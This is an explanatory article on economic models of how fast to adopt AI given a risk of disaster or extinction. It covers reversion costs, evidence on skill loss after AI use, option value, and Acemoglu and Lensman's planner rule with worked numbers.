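# How fast to adopt AI when it might cause a catastrophe: economic models of reversion costs, growth and existential risk

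## The choice the models describe, and the terms they use

Artificial intelligence (AI) may make economies much richer, but it may also do serious and lasting harm. Since 2023, a small number of economists have used mathematical models to study how quickly a society should adopt AI, given some chance of catastrophe. Their work belongs to growth theory, the branch of economics that studies why living standards rise, and draws on older research into what people will pay to avoid dying.

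The models describe a choice about how much of the economy should adopt AI, and when, before anyone knows whether it will turn out to be dangerous. A firm, an industry or a whole country produces with its existing methods, and AI would let it produce more or make its output grow faster. After some years of using AI, however, the old methods may be hard to recover. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, give the example of secondary schools, which may be unable to withdraw chatbots such as ChatGPT once they depend on them, even after it becomes clear that the chatbots harm learning.

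### Disaster and extinction

"Catastrophe" covers two very different events in this literature, and the models divide according to which of them they describe.

A *disaster* is the discovery that AI does large, lasting harm that people survive and can respond to. Acemoglu and Lensman have in mind harms such as disinformation that damages democracy, mass unemployment, and cyberattacks that disrupt production. After a disaster, sectors that can return to the old technology do so, and the others continue to suffer the damage. A *reversion cost* is what a firm or sector loses by returning, apart from the difference in output itself. Acemoglu and Lensman represent this cost indirectly, through an *irreversibility probability*, the chance that a sector using AI cannot switch back once a disaster has struck. They set it at one half in their worked example, which in effect lets half of the sectors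 return with no reversion cost and prevents the rest from returning.

An *existential catastrophe* is human extinction or an equally permanent loss. Aschenbrenner (2019), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, treats it as an event after which well-being is zero for ever. He considers this exact for extinction and a fair approximation for a war that sends humanity permanently back to the Stone Age. This treatment would not cover a slow, irreversible spread of authoritarian rule across the world, since people would go on living under it. Reversion costs don't matter after an existential catastrophe because nobody is left to go back, so the only thing that matters is how much risk society accepts beforehand.

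The models' figures sometimes combine the two events. For the probability of a disaster in their example, Acemoglu and Lensman took the median estimate of *existential* risk from a survey of AI experts, about 10 per cent, and doubled it to allow for lesser misuses. Half of the resulting 20 per cent therefore comes from an event with few or no survivors, although in their model society survives and switches back wherever it can. They concede in a footnote that simply subtracting damage from output may not suit existential risk.

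### Weighing chances and years

Suppose that AI could either raise an economy's output from 100 to 125 or reduce it to zero. The *expected value* of adopting it is the average of the two outcomes, each weighted by its probability. With a 10 per cent chance of ruin, the expected value is 0.9 × 125, or 112.5, which is more than the 100 the economy would produce without AI. With a 30 per cent chance, it falls to 87.5. At 20 per cent it is 100, the same as not adopting. When the ruin is extinction, the *risk cutoff* is the one-off risk above which adopting AI lowers expected welfare.

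Gains and losses also arrive at different dates. *Discounting* makes later ones count for less, at a yearly rate called the discount rate. At 4 per cent, 100 units of output in 20 years count as about 45 today. A permanent income of 1 a year is worth 1/0.04, or 25, today. If that income grows by 2 per cent a year, it is worth 1/(0.04 − 0.02), or 50, and its value rises without limit as the growth rate approaches the discount rate. Acemoglu and Lensman therefore assume that the discount rate exceeds the growth rate AI makes possible. Otherwise every plan that used AI for ever would have infinite value, and the plans could not be ranked.

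Discounting also determines when going back is worthwhile. For example, a sector might produce 120 a year with AI and 100 without it, and a disaster might reveal that AI does 50 of harm there every year. Going back gives up 20 of output and avoids 50 of harm, a net gain of 30 a year, which is worth 750 today at a 4 per cent discount rate. The sector should therefore return to its old methods if the reversion cost is below 750, and keep using AI despite the harm if the cost is higher.

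Extinction risk can enter a model as a rate or as a single throw of the dice. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, uses both. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, begins with a model in which the world runs a *yearly risk* for as long as it uses AI, and goes on to one in which it runs a *one-off risk* at the moment of adoption. A yearly risk of 1 per cent over 40 years leaves a survival chance of e<sup>−0.01 × 40</sup>, or 0.67, so the total risk is about 33 per cent. It falls short of 40 because each year's 1 per cent applies only if the world has lasted that long. At 2 per cent a year the total is about 55 per cent. (Jones says outright that he made both yearly figures up, to illustrate the trade-off.)

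Whether the risk is yearly or one-off affects what a society can still do after adopting AI. If the risk is 1 per cent a year, switching AI off after five years limits the total risk to about 5 per cent. A one-off risk has already been taken once AI is in use, so stopping has no benefit.

The risk of a disaster depends on the *belief*, which is the current probability that AI is of the harmful kind, and the *arrival rate*, which is the yearly rate at which a disaster occurs if it is. Acemoglu and Lensman set these at 20 per cent and 5 per cent, so a harmful AI causes a disaster after 20 years on average. The chance of a disaster in the first year is then roughly 0.2 × 0.05, or 1 per cent. This matches Jones's lower figure for extinction, but the two risks diverge over time. The total chance of a disaster can never exceed 20 per cent, because there is an 80 per cent chance that AI is harmless.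 After 40 years it is about 17 per cent, compared with 33 per cent for extinction. Unlike extinction, a disaster also leaves people who can respond.

### What extra consumption and extra life are worth

An extra thousand dollars means a lot to a poor person and much less to a rich one, as Jones points out in *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, a 2024 article from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR). Economists express this with a utility function, which converts consumption into well-being. One number, *risk aversion*, sets how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. When one person consumes twice as much as another, an extra dollar is worth half as much to the richer person if risk aversion is 1, and a quarter as much if it is 2.

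Risk aversion affects how much unlimited growth could be worth. With risk aversion of 1, which economists call log utility, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, so well-being can rise without limit. With risk aversion of 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, so the first doubling from today's level provides half of all the well-being that further consumption could ever add. Utility has a ceiling whenever risk aversion is above 1. Acemoglu and Lensman set this issue aside by assuming risk neutrality, which means the hundredth unit of output is worth as much as the first.

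To compare consumption with survival, a model also needs a value for being alive. Governments have long used one, the *value of a statistical life*, to decide whether improvements such as a safer road junction are worth their cost. It is based on what people pay to avoid small risks, and is not a price at which anyone could buy or sell an actual life. The US Department of Transportation's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2016* (2016) gives the example of a woman who would pay $1,000 to lower her yearly risk of death by one in 10,000. Her value of a statistical life is $10 million, because ten thousand people like her would together pay that sum, and on average one fewer of them would die.

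Jones starts from the same $10 million. He spreads it over the 40 years that a 40-year-old might still live, which gives $250,000 a year, and divides that by average US consumption of about $40,000. The *value of a year of life* is therefore about six years of average consumption. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), updated in March 2026, gives a newer figure of $14.2 million for analyses with 2025 as their base year. Spread over 40 years, that would be $355,000 a year, but consumption would also have to be updated before the new ratio could be compared with Jones's.

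Such figures are hard to apply to extinction. The US Department of Transportation warns that a constant value of a statistical life does not suit much larger risks. If willingness to pay rose in proportion to risk, someone who pays $1,000 to avoid a one-in-10,000 risk of death would pay $1 million to avoid a one-in-ten risk, and most people do not have $1 million. Jones avoids assuming this proportionality by using the observed value only to set the starting point of the utility function, whose shape determines the rest. Even so, that starting point is based on the wages people accept for slightly riskier jobs, and that choice is very different from a gamble with everyone's life.

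### Who does the choosing

Firms decide whether to use AI, and part of the harm may fall on other people. Suppose AI brings a firm 10 in extra profit and carries an expected harm of 15, of which the firm bears 4. The firm gains 6 by adopting it, so it does, but society loses 5. The 11 that falls on others is an *externality*. Acemoglu and Lensman mention AI-made disinformation on social media, which could be ruinous for democracy but profitable for the platforms. They distinguish *social damage*, all the harm from AI use in a sector, from *private damage*, the part that the adopting firm bears. They measure both per unit of AI quality because they assume that a more capable technology does more harm when it goes wrong. In their example, social damage ranges from one to five times a sector's gross output.

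To judge how far firms' choices fall short of the best one, economists compare them with the choice of a *planner*, an imaginary decision-maker who chooses for the whole society to maximise its welfare. In the example just given, the planner would turn AI down. The planner's choice is best only by the welfare measure the economist uses.

The models use different measures of welfare. Acemoglu and Lensman's planner adds up discounted output and subtracts damage. Jones's planner adds up the discounted well-being of everyone alive at each date, including people not yet born today. Aschenbrenner uses a single representative person who is impatient and self-interested, and who gives the future no extra weight for its larger population. Jones acknowledges that his approach treats a 10 per cent chance of human extinction as equivalent to the certain death of 10 per cent of the population, because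 each person faces a one-in-ten chance of dying either way. Many people think extinction is worse, and a planner who agreed would be more cautious.

Even a planner who does not dislike risk can have a reason to hold back on adopting AI. If adoption cannot be undone and another year might reveal whether AI is harmful, waiting has value. This reason to wait is called the *precautionary motive*. The planner may also be able to pay for *mitigation*, which is spending that lowers the probability of catastrophe. Aschenbrenner's examples include locks on nuclear weapons and better containment in laboratories.

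### Where the question came from

Banzhaf (2013), in *The Cold-War Origins of the Value of Statistical Life (VSL)*, traces the practice of pricing risks to life to a dispute over bombers. In 1949 the US Air Force asked RAND, a military research institute, to design a first strike on the Soviet Union. RAND's analysts looked for the mix of bombs and aircraft that would do the most damage for a fixed budget, giving no weight to the lives of the crews. In 1950 they recommended using large numbers of cheap, vulnerable propeller planes. The Air Force's leaders, many of them former pilots, were furious, and RAND's economists began to study how to account for lives in such calculations. In 1968 the economist Thomas Schelling proposed valuing small changes in risk instead of the lives of identified people, and he named this measure the value of a statistical life.

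Other economists later applied the idea to entire populations. *The Value of Health and Longevity* (2006) uses willingness to pay to value the fall in US death rates over the twentieth century. In *Life and Growth*, Jones (2016) brought the value of life into growth theory, studying what changes when some technologies save lives and others threaten them. Leopold Aschenbrenner, then at Columbia University, adapted that framework to study the survival of humanity instead of the deaths of individuals. His 2019 draft and *Existential risk and growth* (Aschenbrenner 2020) both treat AI as one of several dangers, alongside nuclear war, climate change and pandemics.

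AI became the main focus of this work in 2023. That March the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful AI systems. Acemoglu and Lensman cite the letter and remark that economists had done little to establish whether slowing such a technology ever makes sense. Their model of sector-by-sector adoption came out as a working paper that July. Jones's paper on how much extinction risk is worth accepting for extra consumption followed in November, and journals published both papers in 2024. Aschenbrenner has rewritten his paper with the economist Philip Trammell. They complain in the abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025), that the growing literature treats technological stagnation as perfectly safe.

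### One set of letters

The papers use different notation. The first column below gives the letter used for each quantity from here on, and the last three give the letters in the original papers.

| Letter | Quantity | Acemoglu and Lensman | Jones | Aschenbrenner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | reversion cost | – | – | – |
| η | irreversibility probability | η | – | – |
| D | social damage in a sector, per unit of AI quality | δ | – | – |
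| P | private damage in a sector, per unit of AI quality | γ | – | – |
| μ | belief that AI is of the harmful kind | μ | – | – |
| λ | yearly arrival rate of the disaster, if AI is harmful | λ | – | – |
| ρ | discount rate | ρ | ρ | ρ |
| h | yearly risk of extinction | – | δ | δ |
| p | one-off risk of extinction | – | δ | – |
| p* | risk cutoff | – | δ* | – |
| γ | risk aversion | – | γ | γ |
| v | value of a year of life, in years of average consumption | – | v | ũ |

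The symbol δ is the easiest to misread. In Acemoglu and Lensman it is an amount of harm, which can be 5 or more, while in Jones it is a probability in one model and a yearly rate in the other. Acemoglu and Lensman use γ for the harm a firm bears, while the other papers use it for risk aversion. They also use D for the total damage across all sectors, whereas the table uses it for the damage in a single sector. λ also appears in Aschenbrenner's equations, where it determines how many more ideas a society gets by adding scientists and is unrelated to disasters.

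## Why it is costly to go back to work without AI

Suppose a hospital produced 100 a year before it adopted AI and 120 with it. If it could drop AI and go straight back to 100, its reversion cost R would be zero. If it instead produced only 90 a year for the first two years and spent 15 on retraining, R would be 35 (ignoring discounting).

The table lists six sources of this cost. Most of its entries rest on reasoning, because the measurements are nearly all about skills.

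| Source | Change with time since adoption | Firm or whole sector |
|---|---|---|
| Lost skills | Grows, mainly as people trained before AI retire | A firm can hire people who kept the skill; a sector has to train them |
| Dismissed staff | Grows as former staff find other jobs | Both, but a sector's firms all recruit at once |
| Reorganised workflows | Grows as new routines replace old ones | Both; a firm reverting alone must also fit in with partners that use AI |
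| Discarded equipment and records | Jumps when a firm throws something away | A firm can buy replacements; a sector may find that the makers have closed |
| Dependence on suppliers | Grows as work and data move into the supplier's system | Each firm, or all of a supplier's customers together if it fails |
| Rivals that keep using AI | Grows as AI improves | Only firms that revert while others don't |

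Unlike most of the others, the cost in the last row falls when all firms go back together. Suppose AI cuts the cost of handling an insurance claim from 100 to 80, and competition then pushes the price down to 85. An insurer that goes back alone spends 100 on work that sells for 85, so it will soon lose money or customers. Much of what it loses goes to its rivals, so a planner would hardly count that loss. If every insurer goes back, the price rises again and they can all cover their costs, but trained people become harder to find.

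### Lost skills

The best-known measurement comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems mark suspicious spots on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that introduced such a system in late 2021. The clinics then switched it on or off according to the date, so the same doctors still did some colonoscopies unaided. In the three months before AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma or cancer in 226 of 795 colonoscopies (28.4 per cent). In the three months afterwards, they found at least one in 145 of 648 unaided colonoscopies (22.4 per cent). The 95 per cent confidence interval for this 6-percentage-point fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 points. Each of the 19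 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

It is much less clear that AI caused the fall. Once the clinics had AI, they used it for randomly chosen patients, but the study has no comparison group of doctors who never used it. The clinics also became much busier. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which freed capacity for other patients, and the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 in a period of similar length. Hurried doctors may miss more, and the researchers had no data on how long each search took. The fall remained after they adjusted for the patients' age and sex.

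*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) collects the published objections. One is that the study's other outcomes are hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill, because neither the average number of adenomas found per colonoscopy nor the number of advanced ones fell significantly. This objection is stronger for advanced adenomas, because their average barely changed. The overall average fell by a fifth, from 0.54 to 0.43, and a sample of this size could easily fail to detect a real drop that large.

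A Norwegian trial came closer to testing reversion. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports on 13 doctors who performed 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 per cent of colonoscopies before they had AI and 27.2 per cent after losing it. The seven less experienced doctors went from 31.9 per cent to 39.5 per cent with AI, then to 36.3 per cent without it. After adjustment for differences between patients, the less experienced doctors' rate after losing AI was no different from their rate before they had it.

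For the experienced Norwegian doctors, the odds of finding a polyp were 7 per cent lower after AI was withdrawn than before it was introduced, with a range from 24 per cent lower to 12 per cent higher. The Polish estimate was 31 per cent lower. The Norwegian result therefore makes a lasting loss of that size unlikely, but a smaller one is still possible. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both results may be right, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days and the effect may fade once AI is completely withdrawn. In that case, R would be a few months of poorer performance. But the experienced Norwegian doctors did no better with AI than without it, so they may never have come to rely on it.

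These doctors all learned their skills before AI arrived, but people who start with AI may never acquire them. Randomised experiments have studied this risk. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) reviews one by Bastani and colleagues that is relevant to Acemoglu and Lensman's example of schools that cannot give up chatbots. Access to ChatGPT raised high-school students' marks in mathematics practice by 48 per cent but lowered their marks in exams without AI by 17 per cent. A version that gave hints raised practice marks without lowering exam marks.

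Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, found a smaller effect after about 15 minutes with an AI assistant. They gave some participants the assistant for 11 fraction problems, removed it without warning, and set three more. Among the 585 people in the analysis, those who had lost the assistant solved 71 per cent of the final problems, compared with 77 per cent for those who never had it. Their first experiment found a wider gap, 57 against 74 per cent, but its exclusion rules removed 43 people from the control group and only 6 from the AI group, where weaker participants could pass by copying answers. Fifteen minutes is too short to forget how to do fractions, but the AI group had missed some practice and perhaps also lost the habit of persisting with a hard problem.

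Yao followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website, from 2018 to 2025. He could not observe who used AI, so he looked for likely signs of it, such as solving more problems at the first attempt. Among users with no link to the two big contests that ban AI, those who showed stronger signs improved more slowly, by about 6 per cent of the average gain. The difference between these users and the contest entrants was near zero for people who joined before AI tools existed and largest for those who joined most recently. This is only a correlation, but it fits the idea that R grows over decades as one generation of workers replaces another.

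Using AI can also leave people better at working without it. Yao cites a call-centre study in which agents handled chats faster during outages of their AI assistant than they had before they first used it. In a three-month trial with patent lawyers (133 lawyers at 11 American firms, according to the newsletter The Signal), senior lawyers who had used AI did better than a control group on a later task without it. Junior lawyers showed no average gain, but more of them did either well or badly. Considering skills alone, R could therefore be negative in some jobs.

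Firms may find it hard to tell which case they are in. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), participants solved logic puzzles and could ask an AI for help during the middle part of the experiment. The scores of those who asked for help overstated how well they later performed alone by 0.22 correct answers a minute, against an average of 3.42. Those who did not ask did slightly better afterwards than their earlier scores suggested. An employer that sees only assisted work is likely to overestimate how well its staff would work alone, and so to underestimate R.

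### Staff, routines and suppliers

Companies have already reversed some decisions to replace people with AI. In July 2025 Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced it would cut 45 customer-service jobs after introducing an AI voice bot. In August it reversed the decision, apologised, and offered the staff the chance to stay. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, had said its AI assistant did the work of 700 agents. In May 2025 its chief executive admitted that cost-cutting had lowered the quality of service, and the company began recruiting people again, though it kept the assistant. Both companies acted while trained people were easy to find, and the bank had hardly let anyone go.

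A whole sector that waited ten years would find it harder to go back to work without AI. SIEPR reports evidence that AI may be reducing demand for new recruits, at a time when unemployment among recent American graduates has reached 5.6 per cent. A profession that takes on few juniors now will have few experienced people to call back later. The staffing model in *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (Banerjee and Singh, 2026) assumes that human skill takes education and years of experience, while a firm can copy a trained AI system cheaply. If so, a sector can replace its people with AI much faster than it can train new ones.

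Routines are harder to restore because they involve many people at once. *The partial adoption trap* (Ercole, 2026) models doctors who use AI to write up their consultations. A doctor learns the software in a few sessions, but seeing more patients with the time saved also requires changes to the booking system and to the work of administrative staff. As long as too few colleagues change, anyone who does so faces the full friction of working against the old system. Once enough have changed, the friction shrinks each year and people gradually forget the old routines. Ercole uses this to explain why adoption stalls, but it also implies that a single doctor who later gives up AI would be working against a booking system built around it. The paper is a model and does not estimate how difficult going back would be.

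Dependence on a supplier matters most when the service stops suddenly, as ChatGPT did in Italy in the spring of 2023, when the country's data-protection authority had it blocked for about a month. *Beyond Code* (2025) reports that one study of Italian software developers found no significant overall change in the quantity or quality of their work over a short period, and an improvement among the less experienced. ChatGPT was only a few months old at the time, so few firms can have rebuilt their work around it. The result is best read as an estimate of R soon after adoption, when R should be lowest.

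Firms can also choose to keep R low. A firm can keep its old software, its paper forms and some staff who practise using them. This costs a little every year but makes it cheaper to go back to working without AI. Competitors that don't do this save that money, which gives each firm a reason to stop.

No one appears to have measured R for a whole economy. Adding up the costs of individual firms would not give R, because a whole economy can't replace missing skills by hiring from other firms, as a single firm can, and because what a firm loses to its rivals is largely their gain. The studies of skills cover single tasks, mostly over periods of minutes to months. Acemoglu and Lensman's irreversibility probability of one half is not based on measurement either.

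### The value of being able to choose later

Even a rough estimate of R can change the decision about when to adopt AI. In a hypothetical example, a sector would gain 10 from AI in the first period. In the second period, it would gain another 20 if AI is harmless, which has a probability of 80 per cent, or lose 60 if AI is harmful. Between the two periods, everyone learns whether AI is harmful, even if the sector has not adopted it.

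| Plan | AI harmless | AI harmful | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt now, with no way back | 30 | −50 | 14 |
| Adopt now, and go back for free if AI is harmful | 30 | 10 | 26 |
| Wait, and adopt only if AI is harmless | 20 | 0 | 16 |

When adoption can't be reversed, waiting is worth 16 to the sector, while adopting now is worth 14. Waiting gives up 10 in the first period but avoids a 20 per cent chance of losing 60, which is an expected loss of 12. That 12 is the *option value*, the value of being able to decide after the news instead of before it. If the sector compares adopting now only with never adopting, which is worth 0, it leaves out the option of waiting and adopts now.

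With a reversion cost of R, adopting now is worth 26 − 0.2R, because the sector pays R only if AI proves harmful. This equals the value of waiting when R is 50, so the sector should adopt now if R is lower and wait if it is higher.

Two papers from 1974 established this precautionary motive. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, derived it for a society deciding whether to develop a natural area that nobody could later restore. Claude Henry, in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*, showed that planners who replace uncertain outcomes with their averages will choose the irreversible option too often. Both arguments hold only if the information arrives in time and people can get it without taking the irreversible step. If people can discover AI's harms only by using it, they learn nothing by waiting and the option value disappears.

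### Piloting before committing

*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) applies the theory of option value to a firm that can install AI throughout its business now, run a small pilot, or wait until the next period, when it sees how good AI has become. Installation costs 2, which the firm cannot recover. The yearly benefit is the firm's skill at using AI multiplied by the quality of the AI. Skill starts at 0.8 and quality at 1, and a benefit in the next period is worth 95 per cent of the same benefit now.

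Suppose Tewari's firm expects quality to reach 1.8, but a system installed today would capture only a fifth of that improvement. Installing now costs 2 and yields 0.8 in the first period. The system's quality is then 1.16 on average, and the firm's skill has risen to 1.0 through use, so the second period adds 0.95 × 1.16, or 1.10, for a total of −0.10. Waiting is worth only 0.01, because at its original skill the firm would install AI only if quality exceeded 2.5. The best option is a pilot, which is worth 0.12 after its own cost of 0.12. It raises the firm's skill to 1.2, so the firm would install AI if quality exceeded 1.67.

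The ranking changes if the firm can upgrade its system easily. When the installed system captures four-fifths of later improvement, installing now is worth 0.36 and beats the pilot. On these numbers, the two options are equal when the system captures about 48 per cent of the improvement. If the firm expects quality to reach 2.4 instead of 1.8, this break-even share rises to about 73 per cent, so faster progress in AI can be a reason to commit later. Greater uncertainty also favours committing later. It raises the value of the pilot and of waiting, because the firm can decline to install if AI disappoints, but it does not raise the value of installing now.

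Tewari chose these numbers to illustrate the model and did not estimate them from firms. He discloses that he works for an investment firm that specialises in AI and may hold investments that the subject affects. More importantly, the firm in his model faces the risk that AI will improve and leave it with an outdated system, but not the risk that AI will prove harmful. The cost it cannot recover is the price of installation, and the model includes no cost of going back to work without AI.

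The case for a pilot would probably be stronger if the model included one. A firm running a pilot keeps its staff and old routines, so its reversion cost R stays close to zero, while full installation starts to erode both. A pilot protects the firm less if the rest of the sector has already committed to AI, because the suppliers and trained people it would need to go back may be gone. Tewari leaves out competition between firms, except in an extension that subtracts a fixed cost for entering the market late. That cost makes waiting and piloting less attractive, so a firm worried about its rivals will install AI sooner.

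## How fast to adopt when some sectors could not switch back

In the earlier two-period example, a sector chose between adopting AI now and waiting for news about it that would arrive on a known date. But in Acemoglu and Lensman's model, nobody knows when a disaster will come, or whether one will come at all, and the planner decides year by year which sectors should use AI.

### Output, harm and belief

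Total output is the sum of what the economy's many sectors produce. A sector produces Q<sub>O</sub> a year with the old technology and αQ<sub>N</sub> with AI, where Q<sub>O</sub> and Q<sub>N</sub> are the qualities of the two technologies and α measures how well AI suits the sector. The old technology improves at a yearly rate g<sub>O</sub> and AI at a faster rate g<sub>N</sub>. Suppose both qualities start at 100, α is 1, and the growth rates are 2 and 2.6 per cent. After 30 years, a sector would produce 182 a year with the old technology and 218 with AI.

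If AI is the harmful kind, a disaster eventually happens, and from then on the damage in each sector still using AI is D × Q<sub>N</sub> a year. If D is 3, the damage in the sector producing 218 is 654 a year. The damage grows as AI improves, because a system that writes better also writes better disinformation.

When the disaster strikes, each sector using AI has a probability η of being stuck with it permanently. The others return to the old technology at no cost. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, notes that the model includes no mechanism that would leave a sector stuck, so η has to represent all the lost skills, discarded equipment and dependence on suppliers that make reversion costly.

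As long as nothing bad happens, people grow more confident that AI is safe. Imagine 100 possible worlds that look alike today, with AI harmful in 20 of them. If the arrival rate λ is 5 per cent a year, about 13 of those 20 worlds will have had their disaster within 20 years. A society that has seen no disaster by then must be in one of the 7 remaining harmful worlds or one of the 80 harmless ones. More exactly, its belief μ has fallen from 20 per cent to 7.4/87.4, or 8.4 per cent. In general, if μ<sub>0</sub> is the initial belief, the belief after t years without a disaster is

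μ = μ<sub>0</sub>e<sup>−λt</sup> / (μ<sub>0</sub>e<sup>−λt</sup> + 1 − μ<sub>0</sub>)

The planner wants the highest expected total of output minus damage, discounted at the rate ρ.

### The rule for adopting

The planner's rule is easiest to derive backwards, starting just after a disaster. Acemoglu and Lensman first assume that D is at least as large as α, so the harm in a sector wipes out everything AI produces there. Any sector that can leave AI then does so. It goes back to producing Q<sub>O</sub> a year, growing at g<sub>O</sub>, and that stream is worth Q<sub>O</sub>/(ρ − g<sub>O</sub>). A stuck sector produces αQ<sub>N</sub> and does DQ<sub>N</sub> of harm, so its future is worth (α − D)Q<sub>N</sub>/(ρ − g<sub>N</sub>), which is zero or negative. The loss from being stuck, B, is the difference between the two:

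B = Q<sub>O</sub>/(ρ − g<sub>O</sub>) + (D − α)Q<sub>N</sub>/(ρ − g<sub>N</sub>)

The first term is the old-technology output that the sector can no longer produce. The second is the lasting harm minus the output that AI still provides.

Before a disaster, a sector that uses AI for another year gains αQ<sub>N</sub> − Q<sub>O</sub> in extra output. It loses B only if AI is harmful, the disaster arrives during that year and the sector turns out to be stuck. The probability of all this is μ × λ × η. The planner should therefore use AI in a sector when

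αQ<sub>N</sub> − Q<sub>O</sub> > μλη [Q<sub>O</sub>/(ρ − g<sub>O</sub>) + (D − α)Q<sub>N</sub>/(ρ − g<sub>N</sub>)]

At a discount rate of 4 per cent, a sector with D = 3 should still wait in year 30. AI is then 1.197 times as good as the old technology, so using it for a year gains 0.197, measured in years of old-technology output. In the same units, the lost output is worth 1/0.02, or 50, and the lasting harm is worth 2 × 1.197/0.014, or 171, which makes B about 221. The belief has fallen to 5.3 per cent, so with λ at 0.05 and η at 0.5 the probability of losing B that year is 0.13 per cent. The expected loss is therefore 0.292, which is more than the gain. In year 35 the gain and the expected loss are equal, at about 0.234, and the sector should adopt. Every sector eventually reaches this point if no disaster occurs, because AI's lead keeps growing and the belief keeps falling.

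The rule compares the gains and dangers of a single year because it assumes a sector can drop AI freely at any time before the disaster. Under this assumption, a sector that adopted AI a week before the disaster is as likely to be stuck with it as one that has used it for 30 years. But the evidence on lost skills and retiring staff suggests that going back becomes harder the longer a sector has used AI. If so, each year of use also makes later years more dangerous, and the planner should start adopting AI later than the rule implies.

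Holding back helps the planner because a sector still using the old technology when the disaster strikes cannot get stuck with AI. Acemoglu and Lensman describe a precautionary motive, since the planner holds back despite being indifferent to risk. The rule includes only the current level of the belief, not its expected fall, so a planner who expected to learn nothing more about AI next year would make the same choice this year.

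### Forty years or sixty

Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate the rule with numbers they call reasonable, though they stress how uncertain these are. They set growth with the old technology at 2 per cent, the long-run trend in rich countries, and choose a discount rate that matches a risk-free interest rate of 4 per cent. For growth with AI, g<sub>N</sub>, they start from a McKinsey forecast that automation will add between 0.6 and 3.6 percentage points to US growth. The bottom of that range gives a g<sub>N</sub> of 2.6 per cent, and a point nearer the middle gives 3.8 per cent. The two technologies start equally good, α is 1 everywhere, and D is spread evenly across sectors between 1 and 5.

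Rearranging the rule gives the damage threshold, the highest D at which a sector should be using AI (their Proposition 1):

D < α + (ρ − g<sub>N</sub>) [(α − Q<sub>O</sub>/Q<sub>N</sub>)/(μλη) − (Q<sub>O</sub>/Q<sub>N</sub>)/(ρ − g<sub>O</sub>)]

A sector uses AI if its D is below this threshold. In year 30, when g<sub>N</sub> is 2.6 per cent, the threshold is 2.16, so the share of sectors using AI is (2.16 − 1)/4, or 29 per cent.

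| Year without a disaster | Belief μ | Threshold, g<sub>N</sub> 2.6% | Sectors using AI | Threshold, g<sub>N</sub> 3.8% | Sectors using AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13.2% | below 1 | none | 1.02 | under 1% |
| 20 | 8.4% | 1.13 | 3% | 1.22 | 5% |
| 30 | 5.3% | 2.16 | 29% | 1.57 | 14% |
| 40 | 3.3% | 4.10 | 78% | 2.21 | 30% |
| 50 | 2.0% | above 5 | all | 3.32 | 58% |
| 60 | 1.2% | above 5 | all | above 5 | all |

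At the lower growth rate, adoption begins after about 18 years and is complete after about 43. At the higher rate, it begins after about 9 years and is complete after about 59. The early delay is partly due to the assumption that AI is initially no better than the old technology. Even the least harmful sector would adopt AI on the first day only if it immediately raised the sector's output by 25 per cent.

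Actual adoption has been much quicker. If the planner's schedule had started in 2023, no sector would be using AI yet. But according to US Census Bureau figures in *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026), 35.3 per cent of firms with 250 or more employees were using AI in at least one business function in late March 2026. The comparison is loose, since a firm that uses a chatbot in marketing has not moved all its production to AI.

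The dates also depend heavily on the initial belief. If Acemoglu and Lensman had used the experts' median estimate of 10 per cent instead of doubling it, adoption in year 30 would be 81 per cent rather than 29 per cent at the lower growth rate, and 33 per cent rather than 14 per cent at the higher one.

### Why adoption speeds up

At both growth rates the planner adopts slowly at first and then faster, so the adoption path is convex. Adoption accelerates even though each quiet decade lowers the belief by less than the one before. The belief falls by 3.1 percentage points between years 20 and 30 and by 2.0 points in the following decade. But at the lower growth rate, the damage threshold rises by 1.0 in the first of these decades and by 1.9 in the second.

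This is because the planner's expected loss is the belief multiplied by the harm. When the belief halves, the planner can accept about twice as much harm for the same gain. A fall in the belief from 20 to 10 per cent might raise the acceptable harm from 1 to 2, and a further fall of only 5 points, to 5 per cent, would then raise it from 2 to 4. AI's growing lead adds to this effect. If AI is already the better technology, the threshold must eventually accelerate whatever the growth rates (Proposition 3).

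This shape depends on how sectors differ. In the worked example they differ only in how much harm AI would do. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in their *Online Appendix*, also consider the case where sectors differ in how well AI suits them but the harm is the same everywhere. They find that learning then has the opposite effect, and adoption slows down as it proceeds, once the belief is low enough and if both technologies grow equally fast. Real sectors differ in both respects, so the result that adoption should be gradual is more reliable than the result that it should accelerate.

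### Why faster AI growth can mean slower adoption

In the model, the planner should often adopt a faster-growing AI more slowly. In year 40, 78 per cent of sectors should be using AI if it grows at 2.6 per cent, but only 30 per cent if it grows at 3.8 per cent.

In the sector with D = 3, for example, raising g<sub>N</sub> from 2.6 to 3.8 per cent makes AI 72 per cent better than the old technology by year 30 instead of 20 per cent better, so the yearly gain is 3.6 times as large. But the loss from being stuck rises from 221 to 1,766 years of old-technology output, so the expected loss is 8 times as large. Most of this increase comes from dividing by ρ − g<sub>N</sub>, which falls from 1.4 to 0.2 per cent when the harm grows almost as fast as the planner discounts it.

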